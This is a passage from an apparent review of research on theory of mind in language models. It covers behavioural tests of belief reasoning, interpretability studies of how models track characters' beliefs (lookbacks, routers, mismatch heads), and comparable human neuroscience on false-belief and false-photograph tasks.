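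In a second task, the researchers supplied the beliefs and the models had to label them. One of the hardest labels was whether a piece of information was private, shared or public. GPT-5 got this right 67% of the time, compared with 95% for the number of layers in a belief.

The low scores for listing beliefs should be read with some caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged whether the models' lists matched them. Using Llama 3.3 as the judge instead raised scores by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking hardly changed. The size of the gap between scores for lists and final answers is therefore uncertain. There is also no human score for comparison, and even people who easily predict where Bob will look might leave out many of the beliefs on the reference list.

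### A test that doesn't require a human-like theory

All of these tests mark a model against the answer a person should give. A model could conceivably have its own theory of mind, different from ours but equally systematic. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) designed a test that would detect one in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They reason that a theory of mind is a theory about how mental states cause actions. It should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, apply to different situations, and give the same account whether someone reasons from mental states to actions or the reverse.

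In the first study, a character named Jason stands beside a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is in each one, which may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents.

If Jason acts sensibly, he opens the nearby box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something he likes. That exception applies in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so always answering "box" would be right about 85% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions still fitted the full rule better than simpler rules that ignored beliefs, desires or distance, so it passed the first requirement.

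The second study moved the same problem to a film festival. The character can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Waiting replaces walking, and every situation with fruit has an exact counterpart with films. If GPT-4o used one general theory, its probabilities in one world should predict those in the other. The researchers measured this with a correlation. They also gave GPT-4o the character's action and asked it to infer the missing beliefs or desires:

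| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| The character's beliefs | 0.78 |
| The character's desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over reasonably well. But under a systematic theory, an 85-minute wait might count as a greater burden than a 50-step walk, so some mismatch in the predicted actions would be reasonable. This explanation is less convincing for the inferred desires, where the correlation was weakest.

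The third study avoids this problem by checking GPT-4o against itself within a single world. Its predictions about actions imply what it should infer about minds, through Bayes' rule:

*P*(mental state | action, other facts) ∝ *P*(action, other facts | mental state) × *P*(mental state)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Jason likes only apples and believes the basket has some. A model gives a 90% chance that he goes to the basket if he thinks the box holds only oranges, and 10% if he thinks it holds apples. If both beliefs were equally likely at first, then once he walks to the basket, the model should give a 90% chance that he believes the box holds only oranges. If it gives 50% when asked directly, its predictions and inferences don't come from the same theory.

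GPT-4o's inferences fell short of this standard in both worlds. The researchers then tried a more lenient check. They put the mental state that GPT-4o had inferred from an action back into the original question and tested whether GPT-4o now predicted that action. Any belief or desire counted, however strange, as long as it led back to the right action. GPT-4o still fell short of the near-perfect score they required.

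Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a general or consistent theory of mind. Their evidence is better than failures on trick stories because it doesn't depend on whether the model answers as a person would. But they required near-perfect agreement without testing people, who may not be perfectly consistent either. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o lacks an ideal theory of mind, but not that it is less consistent than a typical adult.

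The study also tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers ran it in November 2024 and had it answer without writing out its reasoning. They expect other models to have the same problem but accept that later ones might not.

### When the user is the one who is wrong

People also need to tell belief from knowledge. "Mia knows the shop is shut" implies that the shop is shut, while "Mia believes the shop is shut" does not. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested 24 models on this distinction using KaBLE, a set of about 13,000 questions.

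The models had the most trouble recognizing beliefs that users said they held when those beliefs were false. Suppose a user writes that they believe Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, even though the capital is Canberra. GPT-4o's accuracy on such questions was 98.2% when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

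Newer models did much better when the false belief belonged to someone else, averaging 95% compared with 62.6% for the user's own, so they probably have some concept of a false belief. Training as an assistant may make a model so inclined to correct mistakes that it answers a question about Australia when the user asked about their own belief. The model would then be failing to use an ability where it was needed, as GPT-4 did when it was too cautious about the curtains. This failure still matters in practice, because a tutor or a doctor often has to establish what someone believes before correcting it.

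### Which explanations survive

Models also pass newly written stories, so memory of particular stories can't explain their successes. They might still be relying on memory of the usual plot, which would also explain the answers about Mark and the cat, and o3-mini's errors on true beliefs.

Knowing the plot can't be the whole explanation either, because it would not help a model with six layers of belief or with Jason's choice between two containers, where nobody leaves and nothing moves. Size also helps. In a study of 41 open models by Sean Trott and colleagues, cited in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models responded more to what a character could know.

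Models' ability to follow false-belief stories may come partly from general reasoning rather than reasoning specific to minds. A false belief, like an old photograph, can represent something that is no longer true. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports evidence from inside two models that they handle both in a similar way, but it does not rule out additional steps that only beliefs require.

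People also struggle with altered stories, which makes some of the models' failures less damning, but that doesn't explain GPT-4o's inconsistency about Jason, which involved no trick. The best reading of the older models' results is that they infer mental states in many situations without one theory that covers them all. It is unclear whether this is still true of current models. Muchovej and colleagues plan to release their method as an open tool, and running it on a current model and a group of adults would show how far either falls short of a consistent theory.

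## How a model looks up what a character believes

Researchers have looked inside open models, first with probes and then with patching. They wanted to find out whether a model that correctly says Sally will look in the basket represents her belief separately from the marble's real location.

### Reading a belief with a probe

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement about the pitcher. They trained probes on the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model, to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it was.

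| Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor think so if she saw the swap? | And if she didn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes | No |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No | Yes |

Probes on many attention heads could predict what was true. On most heads they did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but on a small group in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate. Predicting the belief requires both the statement and the sentence about what Noor saw. A simple probe can't combine the two, so the model had probably already done so.

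A probe can have thousands of adjustable weights, so it may fit accidental patterns. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, checked for this with two control tasks in 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the labels at random, but the probe kept most of its accuracy when they compressed the activations to a few main dimensions, which left it with far fewer weights.

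These controls make an accidental fit unlikely, but they don't show that the model uses the information, or that the probe detects Noor's belief rather than something correlated with it, such as the last thing she saw in the story. Bortoletto and colleagues also found that changing the prompt without changing the story's meaning could make probes worse at detecting the character's belief.

Steering gives some evidence that the model uses this information. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations in the direction that separates the character's belief from the truth. This raised the share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right, with and without the character seeing the change, from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek-7B, the share rose only from 37% to 38%. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The steering seems mainly to have made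 DeepSeek more likely to answer that a character was mistaken, as extra reasoning did with o3-mini.

### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps by which Llama 3 70B answers questions about belief. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers instruct the model to assume that characters form beliefs only about what they do or see, and to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief. If neither character can see what the other does, Bob believes the bottle contains beer, and the correct answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown".

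The model first gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a label that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are all first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are all second. The IDs depend on order, not on the words, so if the story began with Carla, she would be the first character. The labels resemble the A and B labels that Yang and colleagues found in the same model.

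Llama then uses these labels in an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It puts one copy of a label, the address, at an earlier word, next to some information that it may use later, called the payload. It puts another copy, the pointer, at a later word. When the pointer matches the address, attention heads bring the payload forward, much as a cloakroom attendant matches the number on your ticket to a hook and brings you the coat that hangs there.

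The matching is a multiplication. If *r*ₜ is the list of numbers at the later word and *r*ₛ the list at an earlier one, the attention that the later word pays to the earlier one is proportional to

exp((*W*_Q *r*ₜ) · (*W*_K *r*ₛ) / √*d*)

where *W*_Q and *W*_K are tables of numbers learned in training and *d* is the length of the two lists being multiplied. The result is large when the pointer in *r*ₜ lines up with the address in *r*ₛ. The head then copies information from the words that get the most attention.

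To answer what Bob believes the bottle contains, Llama does this twice:

| | Pointer at the end of the text | Address at the word "beer" | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | First character, first container | First character, first container | The label "first drink" |
| Answer lookback | First drink | First drink | The word "beer" |

The binding lookback retrieves only another label, which the answer lookback then uses to retrieve the drink. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this indirect method helps because the model processes the story before the question arrives. The model can store information with an address, then fetch it once the question determines what is needed.

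### An answer that neither story gives

To test this account, the researchers patched activations between pairs of stories like these:

| | Original story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Bob fills the bottle with beer | Carla fills the cup with tea |
| Second sentence | Carla fills the cup with coffee | Bob fills the bottle with another drink |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | Coffee | Tea |

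The researchers ran Llama on the original story but replaced its activations at the last token with those from the second story. If the replacement activations already held the name of the drink, Llama's answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If they held only the label "first drink", Llama should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

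When the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52, Llama consistently answered "beer". When they patched layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories they tested. The model therefore first holds a pointer at the end of the text, then replaces it with the drink's name between layers 52 and 56. A model that only copied the drink's name to the end of the text would never have answered "beer".

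Similar tests located the earlier steps. The ordering IDs are at the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34, and the addresses are at the drinks in layers 33 to 38. In one test, the researchers swapped the IDs at the characters and containers. When the change could spread through the model, the answer usually stayed the same, because the pointer and the address had both changed and still matched. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, Llama gave the other drink. This is hard to explain unless the model compares two copies of the same ID.

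### When Bob can see Carla

In another version, the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his, so Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama handles this with a third operation, the visibility lookback. Llama gives the sentences about who can see whom their own label, leaves the address there, and passes the pointer on to the question.

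The researchers took a story in which one character can't see the other and patched in activations from a version in which he can. They checked at which layers the answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink:

| Activations replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and the end of the text | After 31 |
| Both | After 10 |

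Between layers 24 and 31, replacing only the pointer or only the address had no effect, because the two then came from different stories and did not match. Replacing both restored the match.

What this lookback fetches is less clear. The payload seems to be the ordering ID of the character being watched, which would let the model find what that character did. But the stories had only two characters, so the researchers couldn't rule out other possibilities. When they tried stories with three characters and statements about who could see whom, none of their three models solved them consistently.

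Prakash and colleagues found the same sequence of steps in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Of the 15 models they tested, only these two and Llama 3 70B answered more than 80% of the questions correctly both with and without the sentences about visibility. The patching experiments also used only questions that the model answered correctly, so the results show how a model succeeds but not what goes wrong in altered stories.

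Another limitation of these stories is that nobody in them is ever mistaken, because each container is filled once and a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. Stories like Noor's do involve false beliefs, and Llama 3 70B seems to process them in the same way as the simpler stories. The pointer appeared in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the layers for Bob and Carla. But the researchers describe this evidence as preliminary, since they couldn't repeat every experiment with the false-belief stories. The model also stored the labels in different parts of its activations for the two sets of stories, so it may carry out the same procedure with more than one internal code.

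### Blue for Anna, red in reality

Suppose a text says that Anna believes a red cup is blue. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found that three small models, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, keep belief and reality separate by routing over a value slot that both share, rather than by storing "blue" with a tag that marks it as a belief.

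Steele and colleagues first looked for a small part of the activations that controls which colour the model says Anna believes the cup is. When they copied this part from a text with a different colour, the answer changed to that colour. The same part also controlled answers about the cup's real colour, with 87% to 95% of the full effect. The models therefore store both colours in the same way, in what they call a value slot.

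The model chooses between Anna's belief and reality at the end of the question, in a part of the activations that the researchers call a router. They took this part from a text about someone's belief about another object, such as a green box, and copied it into a question about the cup that the model would have answered with "red". The answer changed every time to "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. It would have changed to "green" if the copied part had contained a colour. A second router switched the answer from her belief to reality.

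To check that the models normally rely on these routers, Steele and colleagues removed them without copying in anything else. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router cut accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

This study also shows how a probe can mislead. In one version of Qwen, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, even though the part of the model that determines the answer at that point doesn't distinguish the two.

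Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs that a text states with beliefs that the model must work out. In one example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. When Carol saw Ben instead, Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief switched in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about what the character saw had no effect. The model stores both kinds of belief in largely the same slot, and the researchers think a lookback fills it when the model has to work the belief out. They didn't trace that step, and it is unknown whether the router is the same as one of Prakash and colleagues' pointers. The test sentences also follow only a few templates, nearly all about colours.

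### Damage to a few parameters

Another approach is to damage the model and see what it can no longer do. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that matter most for false-belief stories. From these, they excluded the ones that also matter most for ordinary text, then set the remaining ones to an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the model's parameters this way lowered its scores on theory-of-mind stories, while changing random ones had no effect.

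This sounds as if they had found the parameters for theory of mind, but the results for individual types of story suggest otherwise:

| Story | Llama 3 8B, before and after | Llama 3 8B Instruct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, and the character is fooled | 66% → 32% | 87.5% → 96% |
| Wrong label, but the character knows the contents | 94.5% → 81.5% | 89.5% → 66.5% |
| Object moved while the character is away | 48% → 20% | 68% → 64% |
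| Object moved, and the character knows | 73% → 50.5% | 47% → 23% |

Damage to the first model reduced accuracy most on false-belief stories. In the second model, which has had extra training as an assistant, the damage mainly reduced accuracy on stories about characters who knew the truth, and accuracy on one kind of false belief went up. The damaged models also became worse at copying a passage of text, and most did worse on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

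Wu and colleagues traced the damage to how most of these models encode each word's position. Changing the parameters disturbs this encoding, so attention heads attend to the wrong words. In Jamba, which doesn't use this encoding, they found no small set of parameters that clearly hurt performance when changed. The damage therefore isn't specific to theory of mind and should affect any task that depends on finding the right earlier word, including a lookback. The drop is also somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers reported results for the amount of damage that lowered each model's theory-of-mind score most.

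### How people keep track of beliefs

There is no equally detailed account of the steps people take. Zhu and colleagues cite brain studies that link reasoning about other minds to the temporoparietal junction and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. In the latter, researchers have found single neurons whose activity carries information about another person's beliefs, which is the human counterpart of what a probe finds in a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates the probe results in models to the distinction people make between self and other, but models and people could make the same distinction through different steps.

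Models resemble people more closely in their errors. What people know sometimes distorts their judgment of what someone else believes, which psychologists call egocentric interference. In altercentric interference, someone else's belief distorts a person's judgment of the facts. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors in language models. A model told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles may answer "New Jersey", the true location, when asked what James believes, or "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really is.

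Mechanist is an AI system that designs and runs its own interpretability experiments. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, it found that switching off one attention head cut accuracy on questions about what someone believes from 86% to 34%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on factual questions from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on belief questions rose to 100%. The model learned to report someone's belief early in training, and learned to state the fact despite a conflicting belief later and more gradually.

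Wang and colleagues call these belief heads, but the first one may simply copy a place name from the text. The text says what James believes, so copying would be enough to answer correctly. It could also explain why this ability came first and why accuracy reached 100% once the heads that favour the facts were turned off. A text in which two people hold different beliefs would be a better test, because the model would have to choose the right person's belief.

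Altercentric interference, in which someone else's belief distorts a person's judgment about the facts, suggests that people and Llama 3 70B may differ in when they work out beliefs. The interference requires people to sometimes register another person's belief without being asked about it. Llama 3 70B stores who did what as it reads, but retrieves what Bob believes only when it reaches the question. People may also wait until they are asked when they have no reason to follow a character closely.

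### What the lookbacks leave out

The circuit that Prakash and colleagues traced uses lookbacks to find what Bob believes is in the bottle, but it can't predict what he will do because it doesn't represent wishes or motives. Predicting that Sally will go to the basket, for example, requires knowing both that she believes the marble is there and that she wants it back. The circuit also depends on information in the text about who did or saw what, and the researchers' prompt even includes the rule for when characters form beliefs.

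According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), a model's representation of a person's belief should depend on what that person has observed, while its representation of a desire should be independent of those observations but help predict what the person does. Bob's labels fit the description of a belief, but the questions about Bob and Carla could not reveal a representation of a desire because none of them is about what anyone will do.

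Some evidence suggests that models use beliefs to predict actions. Zhu and colleagues found steering directions using questions about beliefs, then applied them to questions about what the character would do next. Mistral got both versions of a story right 33% of the time, up from 26%. The improvement is small, and it doesn't show how the model combines a belief with a desire.

People also infer beliefs from actions. If Noor wants to serve oat milk and still pours from the pitcher after the swap, she probably didn't notice it. The lookbacks start from what a character saw, so they can't produce this inference on their own. GPT-4 got both versions of a story right 97% of the time when the story said what the character had seen, but only 40% of the time when it had to infer the belief from the character's actions.

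## False beliefs, outdated photographs and Python variables

A language model may not need steps specific to reasoning about minds to say where Sally will look. It could treat her belief the same way as a photograph taken before Anne moved the marble, which still shows the marble in the basket. Psychologists have asked a similar question about people since the late 1980s, and a study of two language models now uses their method.

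### A belief task without a mind

Deborah Zaitchik-Samet's MIT doctoral thesis, *On the preschooler's problem with the false belief task* (1989), replaced the character's belief with a photograph. In one of her puppet shows, Bert puts Rubber Duckie on a bed and takes a Polaroid picture of her. Ernie then moves her to the bathtub. The child can't see the front of the photograph and has to say where Rubber Duckie is in the picture.

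In the first experiment, four-year-olds usually answered correctly about beliefs but did no better than chance on photographs. If young children failed false-belief stories because they don't yet understand minds, they should have found the photograph easier. The result suggested that they struggle with representations in general.

Later work cast doubt on this explanation. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues gave both tasks to 66 children aged three and four. The children got 56% of the belief questions and 45% of the photograph questions right, but success on one task was only weakly related to success on the other. Twenty-one children passed both, 17 failed both and 28 passed only one, a correlation of 0.15. In a similar task with drawings, correct answers rose from 53% to 94% when the experimenter pointed at the back of the picture while asking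 the question. The children who answered wrongly without the pointing had probably thought the question was about the real scene, which is a different mistake from failing to understand a belief.

### Beliefs and photographs in the brain

Adults can do both tasks, so researchers compare their brain activity instead. In *People thinking about thinking people*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) scanned people with functional MRI as they read short stories. In one, Emily believes John's car is a Porsche because he told her so, but it is a Ford. In another, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground while the film develops.

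A region at the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responded more to the beliefs than to the photographs. In seven people whose region the researchers had already located with other stories, its signal rose by 1.6% for beliefs and 0.7% for photographs. It also responded to stories about what someone wanted, but it responded no more to descriptions of people's appearance than to descriptions of objects.

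The comparison between false-belief and outdated-photograph tasks is the standard evidence that people have specialised machinery for thinking about minds, especially in the right temporoparietal junction. Rebecca Saxe adds in *Theory of mind neural basis* that studies of brain damage and magnetic stimulation point to the same regions. Further support comes from children with autism, who often pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief task.

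One objection is that the photograph stories are harder. Saxe and Kanwisher found that people answered them more slowly, and took this as a sign that the region wasn't simply responding to difficulty. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, draw the opposite conclusion. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction falls as the load on working memory rises, so the region may look more active for beliefs only because the photograph stories suppress it. When 15 people read the original stories, they answered 91% of the questions about belief stories correctly and 85% of those about photograph stories. But Callejas and colleagues didn't scan anyone, so they showed only that this explanation is possible.

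Another objection is that the region may redirect attention. For *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* (2008), the psychologist Jason Mitchell had 20 people read the stories and also do a task in which an arrow pointed to one of two boxes before an asterisk appeared. The asterisk appeared in the other box a quarter of the time. The part of the right temporoparietal junction that responded more to the stories about beliefs also responded more when the arrow had pointed to the wrong box.

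With higher-resolution scans, Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, found neighbouring but separate areas for the two tasks. Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, found that one part of the right temporoparietal junction was active in all five of their tasks and another was specific to beliefs. Attention also can't easily explain the original result. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* points out that a reader has to ignore the apple's present position just as much as the real make of John's car.

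Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, object to comparing outdated photographs with false beliefs. The photograph of the apple isn't false, because it correctly shows where the apple was, whereas Emily is wrong about the car. They think a false sign, such as a signpost that points the wrong way, is a better match for a false belief. Children's performance on false signs is closely related to their performance on false beliefs, and children with autism also have trouble with misleading signals.

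Evidence from brain damage also suggests that reasoning about false beliefs and outdated photographs shares some machinery. Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, showed 11 patients silent videos in which a woman looks inside two boxes, one of which hides an object, and leaves. A man then swaps the boxes. When she returns, she marks the wrong one, and the patient has to use this clue to work out where the object is. In a second version, the clue is a photograph taken before the swap. Patients either had trouble with both versions or managed both.

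Three of these patients had damage to the left temporoparietal junction, which may function differently from the right. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, which combines the results of many scanning studies, links the left side to differences in perspective and the right side mostly to reasoning about beliefs and desires. People may therefore use some mechanisms only for beliefs and others for any representation that conflicts with the facts.

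### Three versions of the same problem

In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues reported a similar comparison in Qwen2.5 14B and, for some of the tests, Gemma 2 27B. They used stories about a food truck, a change of hair colour and a library book, each with a belief version and a photograph version. They also wrote short Python programs with the same structure. These are shortened examples:

| | The representation is out of date | The representation is up to date |
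|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice look for it? **Elm Avenue** | Alice watches Bob move the truck to Juniper Lane, then drives away. Where would she look for it? **Juniper Lane** |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where is it in the photograph? **Elm Avenue** | Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Someone then photographs it. Where is it in the photograph? **Juniper Lane** |
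| Python | `a = ['D', 'R', '8']`, then `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1] = 'S'`. What is `b[1]`? **R** | `a = ['D', 'R', '8']`, then `b = a`, then `a[1] = 'S'`. What is `b[1]`? **S** |

Python counts from zero, so `a[1]` is the second item in the list. The command `a.copy()` makes a separate list, which keeps its old contents when `a` changes. By contrast, `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, known as an alias, so `b` changes whenever `a` does.

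### Scoring each attention head

To find the attention heads that register whether Alice's belief is out of date, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same correct answer:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Where the truck starts | Elm Avenue | Juniper Lane |
| Where Bob moves it | Juniper Lane | Elm Avenue |
| Does Alice see the move? | No | Yes |
| Where Alice would look | Elm Avenue | Elm Avenue |

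They saved one head's output at the last token of the first prompt and put it into the same place in the second. If that head carried the name of a street, the answer should stay "Elm Avenue". If it carried only the information that Alice's belief is out of date, it should push the model towards the truck's old location in the second prompt, Juniper Lane. The method comes from Yang and colleagues' tests with ABA and ABB patterns, where the predicted answer is also wrong for both prompts.

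The head's score is how much the patch favours Juniper Lane:

score = (*z*′_Juniper − *z*′_Elm) − (*z*_Juniper − *z*_Elm)

Here *z* is a logit before the patch and *z*′ is the same logit afterwards. Suppose the logit for "Juniper" is 6 below the logit for "Elm" before the patch and 4 below it afterwards. The head's score is then −4 − (−6) = 2.

The researchers did this for all 1,920 attention heads in Qwen and averaged the results over many pairs. This gave them a profile, a list of scores showing which heads matter for detecting a mismatch. To find the heads that retrieve the answer, they made a second profile from pairs in which the correct answer changed but the state of Alice's belief did not.

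### Detecting a mismatch and fetching the answer

Different heads mostly do the two jobs. In Qwen, the heads that signal a mismatch between the belief and the world are mainly in layers 29 to 35, and those that fetch the answer are mainly in layers 36 to 46. The correlation between the two profiles is only 0.21. Gemma's answer heads are also in later layers than its mismatch heads.

The researchers then used pairs in which both the state of the belief and the correct answer changed. If each head responds to one change independently of the other, its score here should be about the sum of its earlier scores for the mismatch and the answer. Across all heads, these sums correlated with the new scores at 0.98 in Qwen and 0.99 in Gemma. In Qwen, the mismatch scores alone correlated at 0.81 and the answer scores alone at 0.72. Because the researchers patched one head at a time, these figures don't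 show how the two groups of heads would behave if both were patched at once.

Mostly the same heads detect the mismatch in all three tasks. In Qwen, the mismatch profiles for beliefs and code correlate at 0.87, those for photographs and code at 0.85, and those for beliefs and photographs at 0.76. Surprisingly, the belief profile is closer to the code profile than to the photograph profile, even though the belief and photograph tasks both use stories about the same truck.

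### Steering beliefs with photographs

Two tasks could use the same heads but send different signals through them. To check this, the researchers used the belief stories to select 22 mismatch heads. For each head, they calculated the average difference between its output when a representation was out of date and when it was up to date, separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They scaled all three differences to the size that normally occurs in belief stories, then added each one to the heads' outputs while Qwen answered questions about beliefs.

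| Source of the steering direction | Shift towards the other location, in logits |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 23.2 |
| Beliefs | 20.9 |
| Python lists | 15.6 |
| The same directions, shuffled among the heads | Less than 1 |

These shifts are relative to the effect of a random change of the same size. Even a shift of 15.6 logits multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about six million. The photograph directions worked slightly better than the belief directions, although the belief directions had the advantage of being tested on the same prompts the researchers used to calculate them.

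The signals are less interchangeable in the other tasks. On questions about photographs, the belief direction had 68% of the photograph direction's effect, and the code direction had 23%. On questions about code, the belief and photograph directions each had less than 40% of the code direction's effect. The tasks therefore share part of a signal, and each probably also has a part specific to it. The researchers ran these steering tests only in Qwen.

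### How the signal affects the answer

The mismatch signal seems to affect which location the later heads attend to. After a false-belief story, 26 of the answer heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. When the researchers subtracted the signal at four times its normal size just before these heads, the heads attended more to the current location. Adding the signal to true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

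The model's answers were harder to change. Removing the signal made Qwen give the other location in only 5% of false-belief stories, and adding it did so in 31% of true-belief stories. Restoring the answer heads' original queries reversed 21% of the shift in logits when the signal was removed and 58% when it was added, so the signal must also reach the answer by other routes. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal determines whether the model uses the old or the current value, and that a lookback then retrieves the word.

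In the stories, the outdated location always comes first, so a head that signals "out of date" would look the same as one that signals "the first place mentioned". The Python programs separate these explanations because the researchers could vary the relevant item's position. The mismatch heads' outputs correlated strongly with whether the list was a copy or an alias (0.85) and much less with the item's position (0.21 or lower). Patching these heads still changed the answer when the item was in the same position in both programs.

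A further test suggests that the heads may signal that a list is a separate record, whether or not the item in question has changed, so "mismatch" may not be quite the right word. Some programs contained both a copy and an alias, and the question could be about an item that had never changed. The heads' outputs depended on whether the list was the copy, while whether the item was out of date had no clear effect. The relationship was modest, at 0.28, and position mattered more in these programs. If the heads do signal a separate record, they might respond the same way when Alice is away and the question is about something nobody moved.

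### Where something specific to minds could still be

These results make it unlikely that Qwen answers simple false-belief questions by relying on memorized Sally-Anne stories, since the same heads work on Python lists. But the experiments used only three story templates and one kind of program, so the model could still be using a very abstract template. Sahin and colleagues haven't tested whether these heads control the answers to more varied stories, such as those from ExploreToM.

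The study also doesn't rule out processing specific to beliefs, because the researchers patched heads only at the last token. By then, the model may already have worked out what Alice knows, and that step differs between the tasks. In the belief story, the model must infer that someone who has driven away won't see the truck move. In the photograph story, it needs only the order of events, and in the program, only the word "copy".

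Models often fail at that earlier step of working out what the character knows, as GPT-4 did with the transparent containers. A good mismatch detector can't correct such a mistake, because it depends on the result of that step. The study doesn't cover desires, intentions or beliefs about other people's beliefs either.

The right temporoparietal junction, the brain region that researchers most often associate with beliefs, doesn't seem to do the same job as Qwen's mismatch heads. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Branden Bio and colleagues, in which activity in this region carried information about what someone believed but not about whether the belief was true. The mismatch heads do roughly the opposite. On the Python programs, their outputs reflected whether the list was a copy but had almost no relationship to the answer itself (0.06). Brain scans average over many neurons, though,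 so people could have a similar mismatch signal that scans miss.

### Whether a general mechanism counts

Some psychologists think theory of mind is a dedicated, innate system for representing what people believe. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* contrasts this view with accounts based on general abilities. The heads that Sahin and colleagues found don't count as theory of mind on the first view, because a mechanism that treats Alice like a list in a computer program doesn't seem to need any concept of a person.

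But people also rely on general abilities to follow a false-belief story. Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, notes that even a special mechanism for beliefs would not be enough, because children also need language and working memory. Bloom and German (2000) describe a stronger view, held by the psychologist Josef Perner, that children come to understand beliefs as part of a more general concept of representation. If Perner is right, using the same machinery for beliefs and other representations would make models more like people.

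The generality of the mechanism therefore doesn't by itself count against theory of mind, but it weakens the standard false-belief story as evidence for it, because a model can answer using a mechanism that also works where there is no mind. A belief, unlike a photograph, combines with a desire to produce an action. The researchers asked where Alice would go, but she wants tacos in both versions, so the model could answer without using her desire. A better test would vary what she wants as well as what she has seen.

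Perner and Leekam's objection to the photograph task applies to the models too. In all of these stories, the belief or record was accurate at first and then went out of date. Emily's belief about the Porsche was wrong from the start, and so is a signpost that someone put up facing the wrong way. If the same heads also respond to Emily and the signpost, they detect conflicts with reality in general. If they respond only to Alice, the photograph and the copied list, they detect outdated information, and the model must handle other false beliefs differently.

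## Games against an opponent who is also thinking

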